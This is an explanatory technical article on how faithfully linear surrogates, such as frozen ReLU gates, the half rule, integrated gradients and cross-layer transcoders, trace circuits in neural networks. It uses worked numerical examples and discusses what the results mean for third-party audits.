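# How faithful are linear surrogates for tracing circuits in neural networks?

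## Why nonlinear layers block circuit tracing, and what counts as a faithful trace

Circuit tracing is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs in terms of the network's own parts. It involves identifying the internal units that matter for some behaviour and working out how strongly each one drives the others. This would be easy in a linear network, where connection strengths multiply along a path and add up across paths. Because real networks are nonlinear, researchers instead trace a *linear surrogate*, a stand-in for the network with its nonlinear components replaced by linear ones. A trace of the surrogate may not describe the original network, and the literature on whether it does is confusing because it uses the word "faithful" for several different properties.

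### Weights, paths and ReLU

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight* (a number set during training), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

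Without the ReLU, even two units twenty layers apart would have a single connection strength, which could be computed from the weights without running the network. Suppose an input x feeds two middle neurons with weights 2 and 1, and these feed an output with weights 3 and −4. The product of the weights along a route is its *path weight*, which is 2 × 3 = 6 through the first neuron and 1 × −4 = −4 through the second. These add up to 2, so raising x by one raises the output by 2 for any starting value of x. For whole layers, the same arithmetic is matrix multiplication. If one layer computes W₁x and the next multiplies that by W₂, the pair computes W₂W₁x, and each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of path weights.

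If we put the ReLUs back and give the neuron with incoming weight 1 a bias of −5, that neuron stays at zero until x passes 5. When x is negative, both middle neurons are off and x has no effect on the output. Between 0 and 5, only one neuron is on and the effect is 6. Above 5, both are on and the effect is 2. Multiplying the weight matrices gives 2 for every input, which is correct only when x is above 5. With a nonlinearity between two units, how strongly one drives the other depends on the input.

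This happens in real networks. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects boundaries between finely textured and smooth regions, whichever side the texture is on. Its input comes from two sets of detectors, one for texture on each side. A fine-texture neuron in an earlier layer excites one set and inhibits the other, so its contributions cancel when one multiplies the weights through, and it appears to have no effect on the boundary detector. In the running network, fine texture excites the boundary detector in some contexts and inhibits it in others.

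### Where the nonlinearities sit in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. A final matrix turns the stream into *logits*, which are scores for each possible next token.

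Direct connections between layers are easy to trace because the residual stream is only a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that any two layers have an implied direct connection, however far apart they are. They multiplied the weights with which the earlier layer writes to the stream by the weights with which the later one reads from it, and called the products virtual weights. Indirect routes are harder to trace because of the components that sit on them.

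Attention layers move information between token positions. Each attention head computes an *attention pattern*, the weights that set how much each position reads from each earlier one, and mixes information accordingly. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the residual stream, but the mixing is linear once the pattern is fixed. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, one that records the attention patterns and another that holds them at the recorded values. In a transformer with only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. With a single layer, they split into a term for the direct path from token to logit plus one term per head. *Freezing* a nonlinear quantity means holding it constant at its value on one input.

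*Normalisation* divides the stream vector by a measure of its overall size before it enters a layer. The divisor depends on every entry, so changing one entry rescales all the others. If the divisor is frozen, normalisation only multiplies the vector by a constant.

The *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) is harder to linearise than attention. It processes each position separately, mapping the stream to a wider layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and then back to its original size. Each neuron applies a smooth variant of ReLU. Elhage and colleagues concluded that this activation function prevented them from linearising through MLP layers as they had through attention. Those layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so their method left most of the model unexplained. Researchers have since worked around this by either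 freezing the neurons' nonlinearities on one prompt or training a substitute for the whole layer that is easier to analyse.

### Circuits and superposition

Tracing is meant to recover a *circuit*, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined in *Zoom In* as a subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. In InceptionV1, they found a car detector built from wheel and window detectors, and curve detectors built from simpler curve and line detectors. They understood the curve circuit well enough to set all its weights by hand and get neurons that behaved much like the originals. The definition has become slightly looser for language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) let both the nodes and the connections vary with the input, and count one neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

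Arora and colleagues give oversight as the main reason for tracing circuits. A model may take reasoning steps that it does not put into words, and a faithful circuit could expose them. Researchers could also use the circuit to find which units to adjust to change a behaviour.

Neurons often make poor nodes for such a graph. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no apparent common thread. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks that had to represent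 five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each concept was rare, it represented more than two despite some interference, since rare concepts seldom occur together. Purely linear versions of these networks never did this, because superposition relied on the ReLU, the same component that blocks the multiplication of weights, to filter out the interference.

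For this reason, many researchers trace *features*, learned units that are active on few inputs and are each meant to represent one concept. Finding features requires training an additional sparse network on the model's internals, which adds another possible source of error. Not everyone thinks this step is necessary. Arora and colleagues report that a circuit of roughly a hundred MLP neurons is enough to control how a model handles subject–verb agreement.

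### Output agreement

The easiest property to measure is *output agreement*, which is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the original model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a trained sparse substitute and found that the most likely next token matched on 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. These two figures are not comparable, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts by keeping only those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, while the later figure comes from prompts for the memory tasks under study. Other papers report the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and so also reflects disagreement below the top-ranked token.

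Even very high agreement between outputs does not show that a substitute uses the same mechanism as the original layer, though papers sometimes treat it as if it does. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses the 98.7% agreement to rule out a poor substitute as the reason a certain type of circuit did not appear in the small model. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 of the MLP layers it targets in an image generator, finds that the pictures are qualitatively the same on 512 prompts, and concludes that the substitutes are faithful enough for circuit analysis. Both inferences depend on the assumption that a substitute with the same outputs computes them in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to this assumption because matching outputs is a behavioural test, which cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike.

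Output agreement is no evidence of faithfulness when a surrogate has been corrected with its own errors. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the surrogate's errors back in as constants, which makes the corrected surrogate match the original model exactly on that prompt, however badly the surrogate captured the computation. They say explicitly that the match does not guarantee a shared mechanism.

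*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tests what it calls internal faithfulness by comparing the surrogate's intermediate states with the original network's. This is stricter than comparing final tokens, but it still compares the two networks only when neither is perturbed.

### Ablation faithfulness

*Ablation faithfulness* is a property of a circuit inside the original model. Researchers choose a measure of the behaviour, m, often the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. They then switch off everything outside the circuit, or set it to its average over a dataset, and see how much of the behaviour survives. In the form that Arora and colleagues use, the score is

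(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit left intact, and ∅ is the model with every unit in the graph ablated. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated one 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, the result is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

A faithfulness score can exceed 1, so a score of 0.8 does not mean "80% explained". *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. The circuit that scored 3.48 favoured one answer far more strongly than the whole model did, presumably because the ablation had removed units that push the other way. Scores also depend on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored a well-known published circuit and got different values depending on whether it ablated units or the connections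 between them. Filling in activations from other prompts gave lower scores than filling in averages, and averages over more prompts gave higher scores. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without its ablation method.

Terminology is also inconsistent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the KL divergence between model and circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0 rather than 1. Arora and colleagues pair their score with one they call "completeness", which applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed and should be near 0. They also use "completeness" for an unrelated bookkeeping property of their attribution method.

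Ablation faithfulness has the advantage of being measured on the real model, but as a test of a surrogate it mostly checks which units belong to the circuit. A high score shows that the chosen units suffice for the behaviour under that ablation. The surrogate could have picked the right units and still be wrong about which units affect which others, and by how much.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

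*Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the surrogate reaches its results by the same steps as the original. Most readers of a circuit diagram probably assume that the surrogate has this property, but it could match the original's outputs by different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains this worry with sorting algorithms, many of which turn the same input into the same output in different ways.

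Two procedures can produce the same output for every input and still respond differently when an intermediate value is changed. For example, one way to sort the list 3, 1, 2 is to take the numbers in the order given and insert each into its place in a sorted pile. Another is to repeatedly move the smallest remaining number to the end of the pile. Both produce 1, 2, 3, and both sort any other list correctly. After two steps, the first procedure has a pile of 1, 3 with 2 waiting, and the second has a pile of 1, 2 with 3 waiting. If the waiting number is then changed to 0, the first procedure ends with 0, 1, 3 and the second ends with 1, 2, 0. Someone who had explained one procedure by studying the other would have predicted the wrong result, and comparing the outputs of normal runs would not have revealed the mistake.

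Researchers test mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing the surrogate and the original model at corresponding points and comparing the downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues liken the surrogate to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Perturbations test how well the surrogate matches the model away from that point. The test is partly independent of the surrogate, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* concedes, because researchers check the surrogate's predictions against the original model's behavior. However, it covers only the perturbations that someone has tried.

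The sorting example overstates the danger in one respect. Olah notes that a substitute trained layer by layer has to match the original's state after every layer, and two sorting procedures that had to agree on the state of memory after every step would likely be the same procedure. This constraint limits how far the substitute can diverge but doesn't rule out a different mechanism, and Olah builds a toy network in which the substitute learns one that the original does not have. He also thinks mechanistic faithfulness is probably a matter of degree. That seems right, and it makes it harder to decide when to rely on a trace, since a trace may be faithful enough to suggest a hypothesis but not to confirm it.

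The difference matters most to people who did not build the model. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the company that develops or deploys an AI system examines the system and reports to a regulator, a customer or the public on whether specific claims about it hold. The auditor has to support its findings with evidence that others can check, and cannot take the developer's word that an interpretability tool works. When researchers trace a circuit through a linear surrogate, how well does the circuit describe the network itself, and which claims about a deployed model can an auditor use it to support?

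## Freezing the network's own nonlinearities

The simplest linear surrogates need no training. They keep the network's own weights and replace each nonlinear operation with multiplication by a constant. The constants can be the same for every input, giving one surrogate for the whole network, or be taken from a run on a particular input, giving a new surrogate for each input.

### Multiplying out the weights of an image model

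*Visualizing Weights* uses one surrogate for all inputs to study neurons in InceptionV1 that are connected only through intermediate layers. It calls the multiplied-out weights "expanded weights", which researchers usually compute using gradients. The gradient of a later neuron with respect to an earlier one is the rate at which the later neuron changes as the earlier one changes, and standard machine-learning software computes it automatically. If researchers first remove every nonlinear operation or replace it with the closest linear one, the gradient is the same for every input and equals the sum of the path weights.

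The usual replacement for ReLU is a layer that returns its input unchanged, so negative sums pass through along with positive ones. Image models also use max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Max pooling is nonlinear because the position it keeps depends on the image. It can be replaced with average pooling, which is linear because it gives every position in the window the same fixed weight. ProGamerGov (2020) offered both replacements as options in code for visualising weights.

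Expanded weights can reveal structure that is hard to see one layer at a time. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects black and white at the centre of its view, and its strongest inputs come from neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that these inputs together detect the absence of colour in the centre. The method also lets researchers skip InceptionV1's bottleneck layers. These layers compress many channels into a few, so a single unit often carries several unrelated meanings.

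The drawback is that expanded weights describe a network in which every neuron is always on, so fine texture appeared to have no effect on the boundary detector discussed earlier.

### One slope for every input, or one for each

A small example shows what each choice of constant gets right. Suppose a source unit s feeds two middle neurons, which feed a target t:

m₁ = ReLU(2s − 1)
m₂ = ReLU(1 − s)
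t = m₁ + 3·m₂

Multiplying the raw weights gives an expanded weight of 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1, which implies that raising s by one lowers t by one.

At s = 2, the first neuron receives 3 and is on, while the second receives −1 and is off, so t = 3. Each ReLU acts as a gate that multiplies its input by 1 when the input is positive and by 0 otherwise. If we freeze the gates at 1 and 0, only the route through m₁ is left, and the slope is +2. At s = 0 the gates are 0 and 1, and the slope is −3.

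A compromise is to average each gate over several inputs. Over s = 0 and s = 2, each gate is open for one of the two inputs, so the average slope is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5. This is wrong for every value of s, because the real slope is −3 when s is below 0.5, −1 between 0.5 and 1 (where both neurons are on), and +2 above 1.

The table starts each surrogate from the true value t = 3 at s = 2 and uses its slope to predict t elsewhere.

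| How the gates are set | Slope | t at s = 1.9 | t at s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open (raw weights) | −1 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Averaged over s = 0 and s = 2 | −0.5 | 3.05 | 4 |
| Frozen at s = 2 | +2 | 2.8 | −1 |
| Real network | not constant | 2.8 | 3 |

Only the surrogate with gates frozen at s = 2 correctly predicts the small change, a drop of 0.2. It is also the least accurate at s = 0, where it predicts −1 and the real network gives 3. Most of that error comes from m₂, which has switched on in the real network and adds 3 to the target. The remaining 1 comes from m₁, which falls to −1 in the surrogate even though a ReLU's output can't go below zero.

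When expanded weights are misleading, *Visualizing Weights* suggests finding the largest gradient that any input produces, taking the gradient on one example, or collecting gradients over many examples and sorting them into the main cases. In the small network above, the largest gradient is +2 and the main cases are −3, −1 and +2. Frozen-gate circuit tracing builds on the single-example approach.

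### How far a frozen slope holds

In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, a surrogate with frozen gates matches the network exactly at the recorded input, and at nearby inputs as long as no gate flips along the way. Once a gate flips, the surrogate is no longer guaranteed to match.

The distance to the first flip depends on the neurons' thresholds. In the example, the surrogate frozen at s = 2 is exact at s = 50 but wrong at s = 0.9, because the nearest threshold is at s = 1. A layer with thousands of neurons will probably have some close to their thresholds on any given input, so the region where the surrogate is exact may be tiny. The errors start small, though, because a ReLU that has just switched on outputs very little. At s = 0.9 the surrogate predicts 0.8 and the true value is 1.1, and the error grows to 4 at s = 0.

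This makes large interventions the hardest case for a frozen surrogate. Switching a unit off or replacing its activation with one from another prompt can move many downstream neurons across their thresholds, and a slope measured at the original input contains no information about neurons that were off for that input.

### Freezing rules for a transformer

A transformer has more to freeze than ReLU gates. Arora and colleagues use the following rules for Llama 3.1, a family of open language models:

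| Operation | Original | Linear version |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm (normalisation) | xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²) | xᵢ / Freeze(√(ε + mean of x²)) |
| SiLU (activation function) | x · σ(x) | x · Freeze(σ(x)) |
| Attention | Σₖ A_qk · vₖ | Σₖ Freeze(A_qk) · vₖ |

In the normalisation rule, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the attention rule, A_qk is the weight with which position q reads from position k, and vₖ is the information at position k. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU in which σ(x) acts as a soft gate, rising gradually from 0 to 1 as x increases.

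The method, called RelP, runs the model normally and changes only how the software computes gradients afterwards, treating the frozen quantities as constants. A unit's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit. When there are two contrasting prompts, the difference between the unit's activations on them replaces the activation. The whole calculation takes one backward pass. On the recorded prompt, the surrogate's output equals the model's by construction.

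Scoring a connection between two neurons also requires deciding whether to count indirect routes. An ordinary gradient includes every route from one neuron to the other, which gives the *total effect*. If the software also blocks gradients at the MLP layers in between, only the *direct effect* remains. In the small example, the total effect of s on t at s = 2 is +2 and the direct effect is 0, because every route passes through m₁ or m₂. Direct effects are the natural choice for the edges of a circuit diagram, because a diagram with both m₁ and a total-effect edge from s to t would count the influence through m₁ twice.

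### Smooth functions

The guarantee for small changes does not carry over to these rules. A ReLU gate stays at exactly 0 or 1 when its input moves slightly, so freezing it costs nothing nearby. The soft gate σ(x) moves whenever x does. The true derivative of SiLU is

σ(x) + x · σ(x) · (1 − σ(x))

and the frozen slope keeps only the first term. At x = 1, the frozen slope is 0.73 and the true derivative is 0.93. At x = −2, the frozen slope is +0.12 and the true derivative is −0.09. A small increase in x then lowers the neuron's output, and the surrogate predicts that it will rise.

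The same problem is clearer with normalisation. If every entry of the residual stream doubles, the divisor doubles too and the normalised vector stays the same (ignoring ε). With a frozen divisor, the surrogate predicts that the normalised vector will double. Attention patterns also depend on the input, and freezing them leaves out the computation that determines how much each position attends to the others.

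Freezing the slope makes it possible to divide a neuron's entire output among the inputs that produced it, although the frozen slope is wrong even for tiny changes and software could compute the true derivative just as easily. For SiLU, multiplying the frozen slope by x gives x · σ(x), which is the neuron's entire output. True derivatives don't allow this division. For normalisation, they give the absurd result that the contributions of all the inputs sum to zero, because scaling the whole vector has no effect on the output.

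### The half rule

Llama's MLP layers need one more rule. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and computes SiLU(g) · u. Freezing the soft gate turns this into a constant times g · u, which is still nonlinear because g and u both depend on the input.

Suppose a neuron has a single input x = 2, with g = 1.5x = 3 and u = x = 2, and its frozen gate equals 1. Its output is 3 × 2 = 6. By the product rule, its gradient with respect to x is 1.5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 6. Multiplying this gradient by x gives 12, twice the output we wanted to explain.

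Arora and colleagues show that this doubling always happens, because scaling the input of the partly frozen layer by α scales its output by α². By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, the sum of each input times its gradient is then exactly twice the output. A route through ten such layers would count 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. The *half rule* prevents this by dividing the gradient by two at each product. The contributions then sum to the same total at every layer back to the input.

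The half rule is also the average of two surrogates, one that holds g constant while u varies and one that holds u constant while g varies. Both are linear and give 6 at x = 2, so the same is true of their average.

The proof assumes layers without biases. In a network with biases, the biases also contribute to the total. In the small example at s = 2, the source contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and the bias of m₁ contributes −1, which add up to the target's value of 3.

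The half rule conserves the total, but it predicts the effect of small changes poorly. If x rises from 2 to 2.1 in the product example, the output rises from 6 to 6.615. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.6, while the half rule predicts 0.3. Someone who uses a connection strength of 3 in a circuit diagram to predict the effect of a small intervention will therefore be off by about a factor of two after a single layer. Strengths that follow the half rule measure how much of the current value each input accounts for, not how the network would respond if the input changed.

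### Averaging the slope along a line

Integrated gradients is an older method that also conserves the total, but without freezing anything. It picks a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line from there to the real input x, and averages the true gradient along the way. The contribution of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. These contributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs at the two ends.

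In the small example, suppose the baseline is s = 0 and the input is s = 2. The slope is −3 for the first quarter of the line, −1 for the second quarter and +2 for the second half, so the average slope is 0, which is correct because t equals 3 at both ends. The surrogate frozen at s = 2 gives a change of 2 × 2 = 4 for the same move. With a baseline of s = 1.5, both methods give a contribution of 1, because no gate flips between 1.5 and 2.

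Integrated gradients therefore accounts better for large changes, but its result depends on the baseline, and approximating the integral requires a separate backward pass for each step. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, while the frozen method needs one pass. They also cite earlier work that found the approximation noisy in deep models.

Integrated gradients is also less clearly defined for hidden units, because its inventors designed it for inputs. Arora and colleagues describe three versions in use. *Conductance* changes the network's input in steps and, at each step, multiplies the gradient at the hidden unit by the unit's change during that step. The second version averages the gradients first and multiplies by the unit's total change, which gives the same answer only if the unit changes at a steady rate. The third changes the hidden unit directly and keeps the network's input fixed.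 They consider conductance arguably the most principled but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. Two circuits found with "integrated gradients" may therefore rest on different calculations.

### When paths interact

In the example, a contribution of zero from s is correct, but it is the sum of two effects that cancel. Moving s from 0 to 2 raised m₁ from 0 to 3, which added 3 to the target, and lowered m₂ from 1 to 0, which subtracted 3. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, extend integrated gradients to separate the effects of different paths. They multiply the gradients along one path at each step between baseline and input, then sum the results over all steps. In the example, this gives +3 for the path through m₁ and −3 for the path through m₂. Summing the contributions of all paths through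 a neuron gives its conductance, and summing over all paths in the network gives the full change in output.

Cancellation of this kind appears to be common, at least in small networks. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer was highly active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3". It connects to that score through 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths, whose large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. These contributions were similar in size to those in cases where the neuron had a strong net effect. Tracing methods that keep only the units with the highest net scores would probably drop this neuron, even though it takes part in much of the computation.

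Interactions between paths can also make it unclear how much each one contributed. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes d = a + b − ab. Each input has a direct path to the output and another through a middle unit that computes the product. When a = b = 1, the output is 1. The direct paths contribute 1 each, so the two product paths should together contribute −1.

If we measure each path by removing it and leaving the others in place, removing either product path eliminates the whole product. Each product path then appears to contribute −1, and the four paths sum to 0. If we instead measure each path with all the others removed, each product path contributes 0, and the sum is 2. Neither sum matches the true output, which is 1. Integrated path contributions assign −½ to each product path, and the four contributions sum to 1.

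The half rule splits a product evenly in the same way, with a single backward pass. This even split is a convention, because the product needs both inputs and no measurement could show that one of them was responsible for exactly half. Liu and colleagues point out that their values equal the Shapley values in this network, though not in networks in general. Shapley values are a standard way of sharing credit that averages a path's effect over every combination of other paths being present or absent.

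They also checked the method against interventions on the digit classifier. For each of the 100 strongest paths from the neuron described above, they replaced the path's signal with its baseline value while randomly switching other first-layer neurons to theirs. The calculated contributions closely tracked the measured effects, with errors much smaller than many of the differences between random settings. A path's effect therefore depends heavily on activity in the rest of the network, and any single number for it summarizes a range of effects.

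*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) measures each path without using slopes. It removes the first unit's output from the input of the second, reruns the second unit's real nonlinear function, and passes only the resulting change to the third, continuing until the change reaches the output. Ordinary edge patching, by contrast, changes one connection and lets the effects spread along every route downstream, which mixes many paths together. In the small example, replacing s = 2 with s = 0 under *IPE* gives −3 through m₁ and +3 through m₂, whereas the frozen surrogate predicts −4 and 0. The method is a useful check on a frozen trace because it handles each gate flip correctly. However, it still measures each path with the others in place, so it would count the product in a + b − ab twice.

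Measuring paths this carefully is hard mainly because their number grows exponentially with depth. Brunello and colleagues extend a path only while its effect stays above a threshold. They recovered 97.5% of the units but only 47.6% of the connections in a known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They suspect that their search covered too few paths on the larger Qwen2.5. When each connection has one fixed slope, standard algorithms can find the strongest paths efficiently. Integration removes that guarantee because each path's score becomes a sum of products over many steps.

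Liu and colleagues devised a search that works well on small networks. On a laptop, it took 11 minutes to find the strongest 100,000 of about 10²⁸ paths in a twelve-layer classifier. The search is much harder to scale to individual neurons in a language model, because the slopes between just one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take up 2.5 terabytes.

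## Replacing layers with trained sparse substitutes

Freezing leaves a network's neurons unchanged, including those with several unrelated meanings. The alternative is to train a second network to reproduce an MLP layer's output using features, and to trace connections through that network instead. The features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but the trace's faithfulness depends on how well the second network learned to imitate the layer.

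### The first transcoders

Two groups developed this approach for language models in 2024, when the standard tool for finding features was the *sparse autoencoder*, which learns to reproduce its input using only a few active features. Researchers can place one before an MLP layer and another after it, but this leaves the layer itself unexplained. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. An experiment on that input does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes fires without activating it.

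They instead trained *transcoders*, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that the layer reads, and z holds the feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. A transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces, but training keeps most features at zero on any given token by minimising

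‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises wrong outputs, the second penalises the sum of the activations, and λ sets the balance between them.

A transcoder has the same basic shape as an MLP layer, including the ReLU. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the transcoder's nonlinearity is less of an obstacle because sparsity gives its units meanings. If an earlier feature has activation z and decoder vector d, and a later one has encoder vector e, the earlier feature contributes z × (d · e) to the later one's input. Only z depends on the prompt. Two ordinary ReLU neurons in different layers also have a fixed direct connection, but it is hard to interpret when each neuron has several meanings.

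The approach therefore depends on the features being interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both trained on the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to favour either method. But Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) later found transcoder features significantly more interpretable. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a test network with known features, transcoders also recovered those features better than autoencoders in every configuration.

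### Writing to all later layers

The 2024 transcoders were *per-layer* transcoders, each of which reads and writes at a single layer. Tracing through a stack of them often produces long chains of near-identical features. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early has to be amplified repeatedly to stay readable. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. If the transcoder at any one of those layers had not learned its Copenhagen feature, the trace would have ended there.

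Their *cross-layer transcoder* lets a feature read the stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ)
ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) · a^ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

The reconstruction ŷ^ℓ of layer ℓ's output combines features from that layer and all earlier ones, and each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. JumpReLU returns its input unchanged if the input is above a threshold, and returns zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.9 gives 0 and 1.1 gives 1.1.

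Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

The sum runs over all features in all layers, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The penalty includes the size of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

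In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read. However, the original model has no direct connection that writes to many MLP outputs at once, and a cross-layer transcoder may learn to skip steps that the model takes.

### Building a local replacement model

Replacing every MLP layer with transcoder features gives a *replacement model*, which researchers can run on any text. Attention and normalisation work as usual. Each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model earlier transcoders distort its input, so errors compound from layer to layer.

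To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, which works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation divisors, and the input and output of every MLP layer at every token position.
2. Compute the feature activations from the recorded inputs, and replace each MLP output with the sum of what the features write there.
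3. Freeze the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values.
4. Subtract each reconstruction from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant.

The fourth step makes the outputs match exactly. Suppose one entry of an MLP layer's true output is 5 and the transcoder reconstructs it as 4.2. The constant is then 0.8, which brings the total to 5. If the transcoder were untrained and gave −3, the constant would be 8, and the total would still be 5. Every layer therefore passes on the correct values. The final logits match the original model's for any transcoder, so the match is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

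The constants matter once someone changes anything. Weakening an earlier feature can change the 4.2 but not the 0.8. In the original model, it might also change whatever the transcoder failed to capture.

### Computing an edge

The *attribution graph* shows the direct effects in a local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the input tokens, the most likely output tokens, and one *error node* for each constant added in step 4. An error node has outgoing edges because its constant affects later features, but it has no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains where the constant came from. Ge and colleagues also treated errors as nodes without inputs, but they removed them before searching for a circuit. Keeping them lets readers see how much of the computation the features fail to explain.

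The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ · J^ℓ · e_t

where the sum runs over the layers from the source's own up to the last one before the target's. Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s^ℓ is the decoder vector with which it writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. J^ℓ is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that describes how a change to the stream at layer ℓ and the source's position reaches the target's layer and position.

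J^ℓ is the sum over all linear routes, with the MLP layers blocked, so an edge is a direct effect in the sense of the previous section. At each layer, information can stay where it is in the residual stream, or an attention head can move it to another position, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix. When the source and target are at the same position and the route uses no attention head, each term reduces to the dot product of a decoder and an encoder vector, apart from normalisation.

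Suppose the source is in layer 3 with an activation of 2, and the target is in layer 5. Per unit of activation, the source's decoder for layer 3 contributes 0.3 and its decoder for layer 4 contributes 0.2. The edge is 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.0. The source's decoders for layer 5 and later have no effect on this target because it reads the stream before layer 5's MLP adds its output.

A target's incoming edges add up to its *pre-activation*, the input to its JumpReLU. The encoder takes a weighted sum of the stream, which is the sum of everything earlier components wrote to it. Once attention and normalisation are frozen, each contribution reaches the target through a fixed linear map, so the weighted sum splits into one term per source. If the target in the example also receives 0.8 from a token, −0.4 from a second feature and 0.5 from an error node, its pre-activation is 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.5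 = 1.9. With a threshold of 1.5, the feature is active.

The graph is linear for only one step at a time, because each feature still has its own threshold. If the source's activation drops from 2 to 1, its edge drops to 0.5 and the target's pre-activation drops to 1.4. This is below the threshold, so the target switches off and its activation falls by 1.9 instead of 0.5. Ge and colleagues also note that direct effects in their graphs are linear but indirect ones need not be. Multiplying edges along a longer path is therefore reliable only while every feature on the path stays on, the same limitation as multiplying through frozen ReLU gates.

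Software computes all the edges into a target with a single backward pass. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the direct effects computed by *circuit-tracer*, their open-source library for making these graphs, as exact. This is true for the local replacement model.

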